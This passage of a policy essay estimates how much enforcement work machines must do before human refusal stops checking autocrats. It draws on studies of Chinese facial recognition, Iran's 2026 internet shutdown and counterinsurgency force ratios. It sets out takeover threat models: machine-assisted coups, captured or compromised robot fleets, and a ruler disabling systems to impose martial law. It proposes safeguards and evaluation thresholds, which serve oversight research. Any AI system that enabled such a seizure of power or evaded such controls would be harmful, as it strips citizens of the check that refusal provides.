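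Governments facing armed resistance have commonly used densities of 10 to 25 per 1,000 inhabitants, and some have used over 40 in the contested area. Given Friedman's result, I would treat this as the range governments have tried, with better odds towards the top, and not as a requirement. Assad's 3 soldiers per 1,000 were far below it. Counting the part of the security services that probably stayed loyal, he had nearly 10, about the bottom of the range, which fits a government that kept the main cities and lost much of the countryside.

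Both sets of figures are averages over a whole country or region, often for a campaign of several years, so they don't measure how many enforcers face a crowd that gathers in one place within hours. In the invented country of 20 million people with 5 enforcers per 1,000, a capital of 2 million with a proportional share of the force has 10,000 enforcers, of whom perhaps a third are on duty. If 5% of the city marches, each enforcer on duty faces 30 people, even though the number of enforcers per inhabitant is the same as on a quiet day.

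Governments can bring in reinforcements, as East Germany and China both did in 1989, but density predicts the result no better when they do. Leipzig had about 530,000 inhabitants, so the 8,000 enforcers there on 9 October came to 15 per 1,000. Beijing had nearly 11 million, so 200,000 soldiers came to about 19 per 1,000. Only the Chinese government exceeded the 16 per 1,000 at which Kneece and colleagues put the chance of success at 50%, and only it won, but this is a coincidence because the two forces had very different orders.

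## Evidence that automation already replaces enforcers

The figures for police and troops per inhabitant count only people, but cameras, facial recognition and censorship software already do some of the same work, especially in China. Researchers have begun to measure the effects. Nearly all of their evidence is about surveillance and preventing protests, with almost none on machines using force.

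Automation can reduce a ruler's need for human enforcers in three ways. Take the invented president who needs 60,000 enforcers to clear the streets and can count on 40,000:

- Surveillance might keep half of the protesters at home. The job may then take only 30,000 enforcers, so the president has enough without replacing anybody.
- Software might take over the work of watchers and informants. The president can then do without those people, but the crowd is as hard to disperse as before.
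- Machines might disperse the crowd themselves, which would make up for the missing 20,000 directly.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

*AI-tocracy*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), is the most careful study of whether surveillance prevents unrest. They collected 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from news reports and divided them into protests, demands and threats. They also found 28,023 contracts between security agencies and makers of facial recognition among almost three million government purchases from 2013 to 2019. In one contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

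When unrest in a prefecture (an area with about four million inhabitants on average) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. The places with the most facial recognition therefore tend to be those that already had the most unrest, which makes it hard to measure the technology's effect on later unrest.

Beraja and colleagues got around this problem by using the weather, which doesn't depend on what the police have bought. When there is unrest somewhere in China, local weather affects whether a given prefecture also has unrest. An algorithm picked the combinations of 18 weather measurements, such as thunder and air pressure, that best predicted whether it would. These predictions show how conducive a prefecture's weather was to unrest in each quarter. The study then compares how much unrest the same weather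 produces in prefectures with more and less facial recognition.

Leaving out the control variables, the main estimate is

$$U = 0.918\,W - 0.008\,A - 0.227\,W A$$

where *U* is the number of episodes of unrest, *W* is how conducive the weather is, and *A* is how much facial recognition the police had bought by the previous quarter. All three are in standard deviations from the average. If the weather is one standard deviation more conducive than usual, unrest is 0.92 above average in a prefecture with average *A*, and 0.68 above average in one where *A* is one standard deviation higher. Facial recognition therefore removes about a quarter of the increase.

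Also buying cameras cut the effect of the weather on unrest by more than half, although prefectures with a lot of both also had more unrest in average weather. Cameras alone had no measurable effect.

The equation shows almost no benefit from facial recognition in average weather. In unfavourable weather it predicts more unrest, though Beraja and colleagues note that this increase is not statistically significant. So facial recognition seems to have reduced the peaks of unrest more than the total. That could still matter a great deal to a ruler, who needs enough enforcers for the worst weeks.

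Unlike the weather, police purchases aren't close to random, and prefectures that buy facial recognition may have more competent governments. To check this, Beraja and colleagues looked at facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, and found no significant effect on unrest. Controlling for police hiring also left the main estimate nearly unchanged, so extra officers probably don't explain it. But the estimate is imprecise. Two of its four versions are significant only at the 10% level, and there is no clear effect on demands.

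A bigger limitation is that the study counts episodes of unrest, most of which were probably small. The average prefecture had one reported protest about every five months. People who protest only when the weather is good are also likely to be less determined than the 70,000 who marched in Leipzig, so we can't infer from the result whether facial recognition would have stopped that march.

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a newer paper for a conference in August 2026, supports the main findings. It located surveillance cameras in 8.2 million street-view images and compared them with the locations of 136,330 protests in China. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. Cameras alone reduced protests only within about 200 metres of the most heavily monitored places, and some of the protests may just have moved a few streets away.

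The paper's explanation is that facial recognition helps the authorities find organisers before a protest grows. This is plausible, though the city-level result is a correlation. Prevention of this kind still takes some human enforcers, because somebody has to visit or detain the organisers.

### Fewer new patrol officers

The online appendix to *AI-tocracy* comes closest to measuring machines replacing enforcers. It uses job listings from a company that specialises in public-sector recruitment. When a prefecture's facial recognition contracts were one standard deviation higher, police hiring was 0.072 standard deviations lower a year later, or about six fewer recruits in a prefecture that hires 59 in an average year. The share of desk jobs among new recruits rose by 4 to 5 percentage points.

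About 44% of recruits normally had desk jobs. Together, these figures imply that the average prefecture would still hire 26 desk officers but would hire 27 patrol officers instead of 33. Nearly all of the reduction would be in patrol officers, who are more likely to face a crowd.

This evidence is weak. The fall in hiring is significant only at the 10% level, and the data don't show whether the whole force shrank. A police department that has just paid for facial recognition may have less money left for recruits, even if the software does none of their work. The study adjusts for the prefecture's revenue but not for the police budget.

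### Digital repression in other dictatorships

*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) covers dictatorships around the world from 2001 to 2017. It scores their digital repression by combining experts' ratings of six practices, including censorship and monitoring of social media, internet filtering and internet shutdowns. When a dictatorship's score rose by one point, slightly more than a standard deviation, the chance of at least one protest in the following year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points. The average chance was 58%, so protests remained common even with much more digital repression.

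Frantz and colleagues argue that dictators no longer need a workforce like the Stasi's to watch their citizens, but they don't test this claim. Their ratings don't cover facial recognition or robots, and they have no data on the number of police or informants.

Frantz and colleagues found that torture and political killings rose as digital repression increased. If digital tools made violence unnecessary, both should have fallen. Frantz and colleagues think the tools help security forces identify opponents and so choose targets more precisely. If so, digital repression gives human enforcers more to do.

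The effect of digital repression on a regime's survival is unclear. Dictatorships that scored one point higher on digital repression had an annual risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower, compared with an average risk of 3.7%, but other statistical methods didn't confirm this. When a dictatorship increased its own digital repression, its risk of collapse hardly changed.

### What Chinese police have automated

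The purchases covered by *AI-tocracy* end in 2019, and Chinese police now have much better software. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, reports that the country has 700 million surveillance cameras, or one for every two people. Police can use language models to search footage from hundreds of thousands of cameras for, say, a person in a green hoodie. The models also suggest where to send patrols and how many officers an incident needs. Drones can follow protesters around a city.

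In March 2025 the technology company Lenovo introduced a system for managing cities that can carry out decisions as well as suggest them. It chose Yichang and Wuyishan as the first cities to use the system. People there still set the system's goals and approve crucial decisions.

Most of what such software does is work that nobody did before, so a replacement rate based on the hours of video it processes would be far too high. If one person could watch 20 screens, watching 700 million cameras in three shifts a day would take 105 million people, and China would never have hired that many.

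Other tasks still need people. Weber quotes the political scientist Minxin Pei, who argues that millions of informers and spies, many of them unpaid, have been more important to the government than cameras or AI. Police officers check on dissidents in person, and Weber agrees that intimidation works best when somebody knocks on the door. Software can cancel a person's train ticket or block their payment, but it can't detain them. According to Weber, Chinese police robots in October 2025 could patrol and identify suspicious behaviour but had no authority to arrest anyone.

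Weber predicts that robots will start arresting dissidents and imagines an AI system that punishes everyone at a demonstration with almost no human help. Current designs still tend to hand over to the police at some point. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a patent for a system that monitors people's emotions when they meet officials. The system rates people as high-risk if, for example, they have had no steady work for over a year or haven't left home for a week. It then warns the police, who decide how to respond. It isn't clear whether anyone will use the system.

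Surveillance could also weaken enforcers' ability to check a regime by refusing orders, even if it replaces none of them. Weber writes that China's leaders want to watch events directly instead of relying on reports from local officials. If the ministry can see that a road is empty, an officer can't as easily blame a delay on traffic, so passive defection would become riskier. But officials in Berlin watched the Leipzig march on live video in 1989, and the local commanders still held back.

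### False alarms need police officers too

Software that tries to identify future dissidents creates work as well as saving it. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, explain that such a system needs a cut-off for treating somebody as a risk. A high cut-off misses real opponents, while a low one catches more of them but also more innocent people, who may then turn against the government.

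In one of their examples, a system is 99% accurate and one person in 10,000 is a real threat. In a city of a million people, it would flag 99 of the 100 threats and 9,999 innocent people, so about 1% of the alerts would be correct. If each alert took an officer an hour to check, the alerts from one scan a year would occupy about six officers full time. If that many new alerts came in every day, checking them would take over 1,200 officers, which is most of the regular police in a typical Chinese city of a million.

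Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic. That seems too strong, because with 99.99% accuracy there would be only about 100 false alarms for 100 real threats, and software could do some of the checking. They object more convincingly that people change their behaviour when they learn what the system looks for, and that local officials manipulate data to please their superiors. They also accept that AI can help police find existing suspects.

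Software can do the work of many enforcers. In 2022, people in Henan province who couldn't withdraw their savings from rural banks planned to protest. Local officials reportedly turned their Covid health codes red, which stopped them from travelling. A few officials could do this without roadblocks, but it worked only because staff at stations and public buildings checked the codes. Depositors still protested in the provincial capital that July, and the protest ended in violence.

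### Crowds that formed under surveillance

Some researchers doubt that surveillance has given China's government the control people expect. In *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, a comment for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) note that the China Dissent Monitor has counted more and more protests even as surveillance has grown. People still protest about unpaid wages, seized land and pollution. The government still relies on neighbourhood committees, local party officials and community police stations.

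The rising count is consistent with *AI-tocracy*, because facial recognition may have prevented some protests while other causes, such as a weaker economy, produced more. Carrozza and colleagues accept that surveillance may be suppressing some dissent. They think newer autocracies might benefit more from AI than China does, because they can buy a surveillance system without spending decades building a network of human watchers.

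Surveillance hasn't stopped large crowds from forming either. In November 2022, thousands of people in several Chinese cities protested against Covid lockdowns. Weber says these were probably the largest antigovernment demonstrations since 1989. In 2024, tens of thousands of students began cycling the 65 kilometres from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng at night to eat dumplings. The authorities could watch the rides for weeks but shut them down only after cyclists had clogged the highway. Finding organisers does little to stop a craze that spreads online and may have no organisers.

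In Iran, a more violent example, the government had installed AI-driven cameras to catch women who broke the dress code. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that millions of people still protested in January 2026, in all 31 provinces. Human enforcers obeyed orders to fire on the crowds. Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that the government survived through extreme violence, not technology.

### What the studies measure

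| Effect of automation | Evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer protests to police | Beraja and colleagues, Frantz and colleagues, and *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption* all find fewer protests or less unrest | No test of whether it prevents a mass uprising |
| Fewer watchers and informants | Beraja and colleagues find less police hiring, and Weber describes automated searches | No count of informants or of total staff before and after |
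| Fewer people needed to use force | None of these studies measures it | No estimate of how many enforcers a machine replaces against a crowd |

Preventing protests is different from dispersing them. East Germany had no mass demonstrations for 36 years after 1953, but its police could not cope when a large one formed. If Chinese prefectures hire fewer patrol officers because facial recognition has reduced unrest, they will have fewer people to send when a crowd forms anyway. Automated surveillance could therefore make uprisings rarer while making a government more dependent on its remaining enforcers.

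### Operators, technicians and suppliers

Automated enforcement still needs people who could refuse to do their jobs. Operators respond to alerts and steer drones, technicians repair the equipment, suppliers update the software, and commanders decide what to use the technology for.

On 8 January 2026, during a crackdown on protests, Iran's government began shutting down the internet. *Iran's internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation* (Prakash, 2026) calls the shutdown one of the most extensive ever. Alireza Rafiei, the chief executive of Irancell, the country's second-largest mobile operator, delayed carrying out the order for "probably an hour or an hour and a half", as the cybersecurity expert Amir Rashidi estimated in L'Orient Today's *Internet in Iran the history of the great blackout*.

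Irancell claims 70 million subscribers, so one executive may have kept tens of millions of people connected for an extra hour. A soldier who refuses to shoot affects far fewer people. Iran International reported that Rasaei, an Iranian member of parliament, complained that the shutdown had come only at 10 pm because some people had refused, and claimed that there would have been fewer casualties if they had complied. He was trying to assign blame, but his complaint suggests that the delay mattered to the government.

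The shutdown went ahead anyway, and Rafiei lost his job. The Iranian news agency Fars reported that Irancell had disobeyed orders, according to CTV News' *CEO of Iranian telecom operator fired for failing to block internet*. We don't know whether Rafiei objected to the crackdown, worried about lost revenue or had some other reason. His refusal, like General Xu's in Beijing, removed one person from an operation that continued without him.

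A foreign shareholder did not protect Rafiei either. The South African company MTN owns 49% of Irancell, but the authorities removed him without informing MTN, as Bloomberg's *MTN’s Iran troubles deepen with CEO ousted over shutdown delay* (2026) reports. A foreign supplier would have more power than MTN did if the government could not run the supplier's machines without its help.

A supplier's staff can also refuse. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a US military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and the company decided not to renew its contract. Other companies then took over the work. Google's employees could protest openly without going to prison, which would be much harder for people who work for a dictatorship.

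Technicians may have more power over a long period than in a crisis. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a ruler has 10,000 enforcement machines, each of which breaks down at random once every 30 days on average. If all the technicians stop work, about 97% of the machines still run after a day, 55% after 18 days and 14% after two months. A strike would take effect too slowly to stop a one-night coup. It might weaken a ruler during an uprising as long as the 18-day one that brought down Mubarak, and it would be a serious problem for anyone trying to rule a hostile country for years.

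Operators and commanders can refuse in time to stop a crackdown, because the machines need their instructions that day. As in Leipzig, a handful of people could be enough to stop it, unless the ruler can send orders directly to the machines.

Refusals by operators and technicians would be harder for others to see than refusals by soldiers. When soldiers join a crowd, other units soon hear about it, and some may follow. If a drone operator fakes a technical fault or a technician deliberately leaves out an update, others may not follow because they don't know it was a refusal.

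## Turning the historical numbers into an automation threshold

The calculation below assumes that a ruler's operators and technicians obey, and estimates how much of the enforcement work machines must do before refusal by everyone else stops mattering. It is only an illustration, and its results are no more reliable than the historical force densities and usable fractions it uses as inputs.

Let *R* be the required force and *U* the usable force. Machines have to make up the difference, so the automated share must be at least

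$$A = 1 - \frac{U}{R}$$

If *U* is as large as *R*, the refusal check has failed without any machines.

If surveillance reduced the work of enforcement by the same fraction, the existing enforcers could manage the rest alone, which Kulveit and colleagues fear might happen.

The number of machines also depends on the replacement rate *k*, net of support staff:

$$N = \frac{R - U}{k}$$

### Ten million people and 20,000 obedient enforcers

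A hypothetical country has 10 million inhabitants and 60,000 enforcers, of whom 20,000 would obey an order to use violence against the population. That third of the force is about the same as the share of the Syrian army that Assad could use in 2013. The table shows, for four of the densities from the counterinsurgency studies, what machines would have to do for the ruler to hold the country against armed resistance.

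| Enforcers required per 1,000 inhabitants | Required force | Automated share | Machines if each replaces one person | Machines if each replaces five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8, the minimum for mild conflicts | 28,000 | 29% | 8,000 | 1,600 |
| 13, the starting point that McGrath suggested | 130,000 | 85% | 110,000 | 22,000 |
| 20, the best-known figure for severe conflicts | 200,000 | 90% | 180,000 | 36,000 |
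| 40, a high figure for contested areas | 400,000 | 95% | 380,000 | 76,000 |

The number of machines varies far more between these cases than the automated share does. From 2.8 to 20 per 1,000, the share roughly triples, while the number of machines grows more than twentyfold. The last three shares look almost the same, but the fourth case requires more than three times as many machines as the second.

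The 29% threshold is also much less certain than the 90% threshold. The densities count nominal force, so if only three quarters of those enforcers were usable, the true requirements are 2.1 and 15 per 1,000 instead of 2.8 and 20. The threshold for a severe conflict then falls only from 90% to 87%, but the threshold for a mild one falls from 29% to 5%. When a ruler already has almost enough people, a small error in the estimate of how many he has or how many he needs can eliminate the gap that machines would fill.

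### Small improvements can change the replacement rate a lot

A machine that gets less done per hour than a person can still replace one, because it can work longer hours. Someone on a 40-hour week is on duty for less than a quarter of the time. A robot that runs for 18 hours a day works 126 hours a week, the hours of 3.15 people. If it gets a fifth as much done per hour as a person, it does the work of 0.63 people. But if every two robots need one full-time technician or operator, each robot replaces only 0.13 people on net.

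Suppose a better model gets two fifths as much done per hour as a person. The robot does the work of 1.26 people and still takes up half a person's time, so its replacement rate is 0.76. Performance has doubled, but the replacement rate has risen almost sixfold. The ruler in the mild case would need about 10,500 of these robots, compared with about 62,000 of the old ones.

An evaluator who waited for a robot to match a police officer would therefore notice the danger late. But the calculation exaggerates the robots' advantage in a crisis, because people also work much longer shifts then.

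### The threshold for different numbers of obedient enforcers

The usable fraction of a regime's enforcers has ranged from almost none, in Syria in December 2024, to nearly all, in Bahrain and Iran. Applying these fractions to the invented country's 60,000 enforcers gives very different thresholds.

| Share of the 60,000 who obey | Usable force | Automated share at 2.8 per 1,000 | At 10 per 1,000 | At 20 per 1,000 |
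|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A fifth | 12,000 | 57% | 88% | 94% |
| A third | 20,000 | 29% | 80% | 90% |
| Half | 30,000 | None needed | 70% | 85% |
| Nearly all | 60,000 | None needed | 40% | 70% |

Estimates of the share of Libya's enforcers who stayed loyal range from roughly a fifth to a half. As the loyal share rises across that range, the automation threshold for a mild conflict falls from 57% to zero, while the threshold for a severe one falls only from 94% to 85%. Better information about enforcers' loyalty would therefore help most in countries where holding power takes little force. Where it takes a lot, the main uncertainty is how much force is needed.

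Stopping a mass uprising is harder to put into the formula, because the ratio of protesters to enforcers is a poor guide to who wins. A crowd of 3.5% of the population would be 350,000 people. The Chinese army cleared Beijing with roughly one soldier for every five protesters. At that ratio, the ruler would need 70,000 enforcers, 71% of them automated. Soviet troops crushed the East German revolt of 1953 with one soldier for every 25 or more protesters. At that ratio, 14,000 enforcers would be enough, and the ruler already has 20,000. Both armies were willing to shoot, so neither figure applies to a government that wants to avoid killing people.

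### Seizing the centre of government

A coup by three battalions would take at most about 3,000 soldiers, and a tenth of the invented country's force, the share Davidson mentioned, is 6,000. Both figures assume that everyone else stands aside. The soldiers usable for a coup also differ from those usable for repression, because someone who would fire on protesters for the president may not join a plot against the president.

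| People who join the plot | Automated share if the plot needs 3,000 enforcers | Automated share if it needs 6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100% (machines doing the work of 3,000) | 100% (6,000) |
| 1,000 | 67% (2,000) | 83% (5,000) |
| 3,000 | None needed | 50% (3,000) |

Machines can do most of the work of a coup even when the army is almost entirely human. In the case where the coup needs 3,000 people and has 1,000 human plotters, machines do the work of the other 2,000. That is two thirds of the coup's work, but only as much as 3% of the country's enforcers would do. For this task, an evaluator should focus on how many machines one group could control and pay little attention to how automated the whole army is.

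The plot becomes much harder if other people resist. Suppose a tenth of the 59,000 enforcers who did not join fight back, and the plotters have to match them one for one. The requirement then rises from 3,000 to 8,900, and the machines have to do the work of 7,900 people instead of 2,000.

### Machines change how many people obey

So far *U* has been a fixed number, but machines could bring waverers back by making the ruler look stronger, or drive away enforcers who fear for their jobs or status.

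Let *a* be the number of people who return to duty for each enforcer's worth of machine work, with a negative *a* if people leave. The machines then have to do the work of

$$W = \frac{R - U}{1 + a}$$

people, as long as there are still waverers to win back or loyal people to lose. The values of 0.5 and −0.5 below are invented .

| Effect of the machines on people | Required force of 28,000 | Required force of 200,000 |
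|---|---|---|
| None | 29% (work of 8,000) | 90% (180,000) |
| One person returns for every two replaced | 19% (5,300) | 70% (140,000) |
| One person leaves for every two replaced | 57% (16,000) | 100% (200,000) |

In the large task, the machines either win back all 40,000 waverers or drive away all 20,000 loyal enforcers long before they reach the threshold. In the small task, the threshold is three times as high when people leave as when they return. If one person left for every person replaced, the machines would bring the ruler no closer to the goal until no human enforcers remained.

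Both effects could occur in the same country, but probably at different times. Officers learn of the threat to their careers when the government starts buying machines, perhaps years before a crisis, and they may object or resign while it is still safe. The ruler's apparent chance of winning matters most once people are in the streets. A government might therefore lose enforcers during the purchase and win some back during the uprising, and a survey of morale in the years between would underestimate *U*.

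If a few machines set off a cascade that brought wavering enforcers back to the regime's side, people would still do nearly all of the enforcing. The machines' measured share of the work would be tiny, even though the check that refusal places on the regime would have failed.

### Machines that fail together or change hands

Robots that run the same software can all fail on the same day, which rarely happens with people. Suppose a ruler has 10,000 robots, each with a 10% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, between 8,900 and 9,100 robots work on almost any day, and a modest reserve can replace the rest. If the robots all fail together, the ruler has 10,000 of them on about nine days out of ten and none on the others. A reserve of the same robots would fail too, so on those days the usable human force has to be enough by itself.

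Forethought suggests why a country's military machines might share weaknesses. If one AI project is far ahead of the others, its systems may design most of these machines and reuse the same techniques and software. An attacker could then compromise most of them by exploiting a few flaws.

Capture is worse for the ruler than breakdown. In the mild case, the ruler has 20,000 people and machines that do the work of 8,000. If opponents capture a quarter of the machines, the ruler's force falls from the equivalent of 28,000 enforcers to 26,000, and matching the captured machines one for one takes another 2,000. The shortfall is therefore 4,000, twice what it would be if the same machines had broken down.

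This is a good objection to the idea that reaching the threshold makes a ruler safe, but it should not reassure the population much, because those most able to take over thousands of military machines are probably a rival government or a small group with exceptional hacking ability. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the attacker is the president, who disables some of the army's systems and uses the rest to impose martial law.

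*Algorithmic A-Legality* also argues, as part of its objection about machine loyalty, that AI agents could move, change or multiply very quickly. This affects the formula only if the agents fail to carry out orders. If they carried out 90% of orders, the ruler in the mild case would need 8,900 machines instead of 8,000, which is a small difference. The failures would matter much more if the orders not carried out were always orders to shoot.

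Whether machines would refuse that order depends on how people build them. Forethought wrote in 2025 that existing military AI systems were designed only to follow instructions, leaving human operators responsible for keeping to the law. Engineers would have to add the ability to refuse, and Forethought expects that people may not trust machines with such judgments. For now, then, it is a mistake to count on machines refusing orders as a safeguard.

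### Strikes and the work that isn't enforcement

A population can also defeat a ruler by refusing to work. Robots that clear every street don't keep the power stations running, so a ruler who wants a functioning country also has to pass a separate threshold for labour. If essential services need 1 million workers and 600,000 turn up, machines have to do the other 40% of the work.

Rulers can try to force strikers back to work, but that increases the force they need. A ruler who could automate both enforcement and labour would escape this problem. *The Robot Lords and the end of People Power* (Smith, 2014) described this combination before current AI existed. In it, a wealthy elite with robot armies and little need for anyone's labour lives in fortified enclaves while most people struggle outside.

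Cost could delay automation. Forethought cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to run and might cost less than $1 an hour once factories mass-produce them. At $18 an hour, replacing the 400,000 strikers for 2,000 hours a year would cost about $14 billion annually, which is probably too much for a country of 10 million unless it is rich. At $1 an hour, it would cost $0.8 billion. These figures hold only if robots can do the job at all, and Forethought says they would need significant technical progress to match people at every task.

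Losing the power to strike could affect citizens' voting rights as well as the outcome of an uprising. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews explanations for the rise of democracy and concludes that rulers shared power largely because they needed citizens as soldiers, taxpayers and educated workers. Many European countries extended the vote around the time of major wars, when governments were asking people to fight. If automation removes those needs, elites may come to see voting rights as a burden that brings them no benefit.

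The closest existing examples are probably the oil-rich Gulf monarchies, whose income depends little on their citizens' work. Von Knebel notes that such governments still provide services and can be popular and very stable. A ruler with automated labour might similarly pay people to stay calm, which would reduce the force needed without threatening violence.

Von Knebel also gives reasons to expect a slower change. Drones are unlikely to replace everyone in the armed forces soon, and AI development still depends on scarce human talent. Autonomous weapons may also spread to groups outside government. The government would then need more enforcers to control armed opponents, so *R* could rise while it was still buying its own machines.

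### Whether robots can hold a hostile country

Some critics of *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an essay posted online in April 2026, argue that no number of robots would be enough to rule people who reject the government. According to the essay, armoured horsemen favoured autocracies, and gunpowder then favoured states that could raise mass armies. Robots may now allow governments to produce military power without being popular. Mass protests could become easy to ignore, although individual hackers and saboteurs might still disrupt large systems.

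The essay's history is open to doubt. One commenter objected that longbows, pikes and gunpowder had ended the dominance of cavalry by about 1500, long before democracy spread. Another argued that ordinary people gain power when the most effective soldiers form a large, skilled class, as in Athens, and not when armies consist of interchangeable peasants. Von Knebel's review supports part of the essay. It finds good evidence that rulers granted the vote in exchange for soldiers, but little connection between democracy and how many guns citizens own.

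But the main dispute is about the future. The most persistent critic argued that beating an army is easier than occupying the country afterward, because the winner has to convince people that the new government is legitimate. On this view, a ruler without legitimacy can't draw much power from a modern economy, and robots are no better than soldiers at persuading people. A defender of the essay replied that a ruler who only wanted resources wouldn't need the population's support, just enough robots to guard the mines that supply material for more robots.

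The critic thinks *R* has no upper limit in a hostile country, while the defender thinks the ruler can settle for controlling only part of it. On the defender's view, if the mining region has 500,000 inhabitants, even a density of 40 enforcers per 1,000 requires only 20,000, which the invented ruler already has. But this assumes that the mines, ports and repair shops can run without local workers, so it also depends on the labour threshold.

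The critic is right that ruling by force alone takes many troops. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* found that foreign armies that tried to win over the population needed fewer troops per inhabitant than those that relied on coercion. The American occupation of Japan and British rule in India also depended on the cooperation of enormous numbers of local people.

Those rulers needed compliance more than belief, though, so "legitimacy" is too strong a word. People also cooperate because they are afraid, because they need wages or because everyone else is cooperating. East Germans went to work for 36 years after the revolt of 1953, even though their government turned out to have very little support. Surveillance and force can produce some compliance, but how much varies from place to place. According to ACOUP's *Against the State* (2026), a history blog's primer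 on insurgency and protest, local conditions heavily shape any movement against a state, particularly the kind of state it faces and the political alignment of the people.

The critic allowed one exception, that robots could secure the mines if the ruler was willing to kill or drive out the people living there. Another participant then suggested that the whole disagreement depended on this willingness.

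That seems right, and it weakens the objection more than the critic acknowledged. Human enforcers are most likely to refuse orders for mass killing, so a ruler who depends on them may be willing to give such an order but unable to have it carried out. Machines would remove that obstacle. An evaluator who relied on the legitimacy objection would be assuming that rulers with obedient machines will never be willing to order a massacre, and nothing in the record of the last century supports that assumption.

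### What an evaluator could measure

For the invented country, the calculations give a range for each of the three tasks.

| Task | Machine work needed, in human enforcers | Automated share of the task | Replacement rate at which 20,000 machines are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizing the centre of government, with 1,000 human plotters | 2,000 to 7,900 | 67% to 89% | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| Stopping a mass uprising | 0 to 50,000 | 0% to 71% | 0 to 2.5 |
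| Holding a hostile country | 8,000 to 180,000 | 29% to 90% | 0.4 to 9 |

The last column turns the historical numbers into a threshold a developer could test. A company that expects customers to deploy about 20,000 of its robots in such a country should start to worry when each robot does a tenth of an enforcer's work, after subtracting support staff, which is well short of a robot soldier. Holding the country might take a replacement rate of 9, meaning each robot does the work of nine enforcers, which is far beyond what that robot could do.

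An early-warning level should be well below these figures, because the estimates are poor and governments can buy machines faster than legislators can agree on rules. One reasonable choice is a quarter of the lowest estimate for a coup, which means machines doing the work of 500 enforcers under the control of one person or group. If the amount of machine work doubled every year, this level would give two years' notice. Five hundred enforcers is less than 1% of the country's force, so the warning could come while the army still looked entirely human.

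Capability tests alone can't provide this warning. A country with 10,000 robots that each replace a tenth of a person has 1,000 enforcers' worth of machine work, and one with 500 robots that each replace four people has twice as much. To compare them, an evaluator needs to know how many people each machine replaces at each task, how many machines there are, how many people support them, who supplies them and who can give them orders. The evaluator should also count civilian machines that someone could quickly convert. Forethought makes this point about general-purpose robots and the factories that build them, because their potential uses matter more than their intended purpose.

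Evaluators should also publish their assumptions with any number. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016) describes how, before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Quinlivan applied the ratio of 20 per 1,000 to 25 million Iraqis and got a requirement of 500,000 foreign troops. The ratio may have been a useful warning that the invasion force was too small, but it was never precise enough to show by how much. An automation threshold relies on the same studies and adds guesses about machines that don't exist yet.

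### Rules that change the calculation

Forethought's 2025 report proposes several rules for autonomous weapons that affect different parts of the calculation. The most direct would ban the use of fully autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens. The weapons could operate abroad, or at home against foreign invaders or hostile AI systems, but only the human army could respond to a human insurrection. Forethought calls this idea more speculative than its proposal to make such weapons obey the law.

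The ban would set the replacement rate for domestic violence to zero. The threshold would not change, but no number of machines could reach it. Machines could still help indirectly by freeing people for the crackdown. Suppose the invented country has another 10,000 soldiers at its borders and machines take over their work. If a third of those soldiers would obey orders to join the crackdown, the usable force rises from 20,000 to 23,300, and the shortfall in the mild case drops from 29% of the required force to 17%. The ban also wouldn't cover cameras or unarmed robots, and a ruler might try to get around it by claiming that the protesters were foreign agents.

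A limit on how many machines one person can command would make human refusal matter again. If each machine replaces one enforcer and each officer can command at most 500 machines, replacing 8,000 enforcers takes 16 officers. If about a fifth of the officers refuse, roughly 1,600 machines stay idle, and the ruler no longer has enough enforcers in the mild case. But a plot that needs 2,000 machines would have to recruit only four officers, so anyone setting the limit should start from the figures for a coup.

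As an alternative, Forethought suggests that large groups of machines could require approval from several people, with more approvals for bigger changes in objectives and possibly a court veto. If five people must all agree and each has a 20% chance of refusing, only about a third of orders go through. But that assumes they decide independently. They might all agree because they owe their jobs to the same president, or all refuse because each expects the others to refuse.

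Forethought also wants a remote off-switch that doesn't depend on the machines' own judgment. The switch could stop all the machine work in an emergency, but it would protect the public only if someone other than the ruler could use it. A ruler with the only switch could turn off any machines protecting parliament.

Buying from several suppliers limits how many machines a single dishonest supplier could turn against the government. If five suppliers each provide 1,600 of the country's 8,000 machines, one supplier's machines plus 1,000 human plotters fall short of the 3,000 enforcers needed for a small coup. If the fleet doubles, each supplier provides 3,200 machines, which is enough without any human plotters. A cap on each supplier's share therefore gives less protection as the fleet grows, unlike a cap on the number of machines each can provide. Neither cap would restrain a ruler who lawfully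 commands all the machines.
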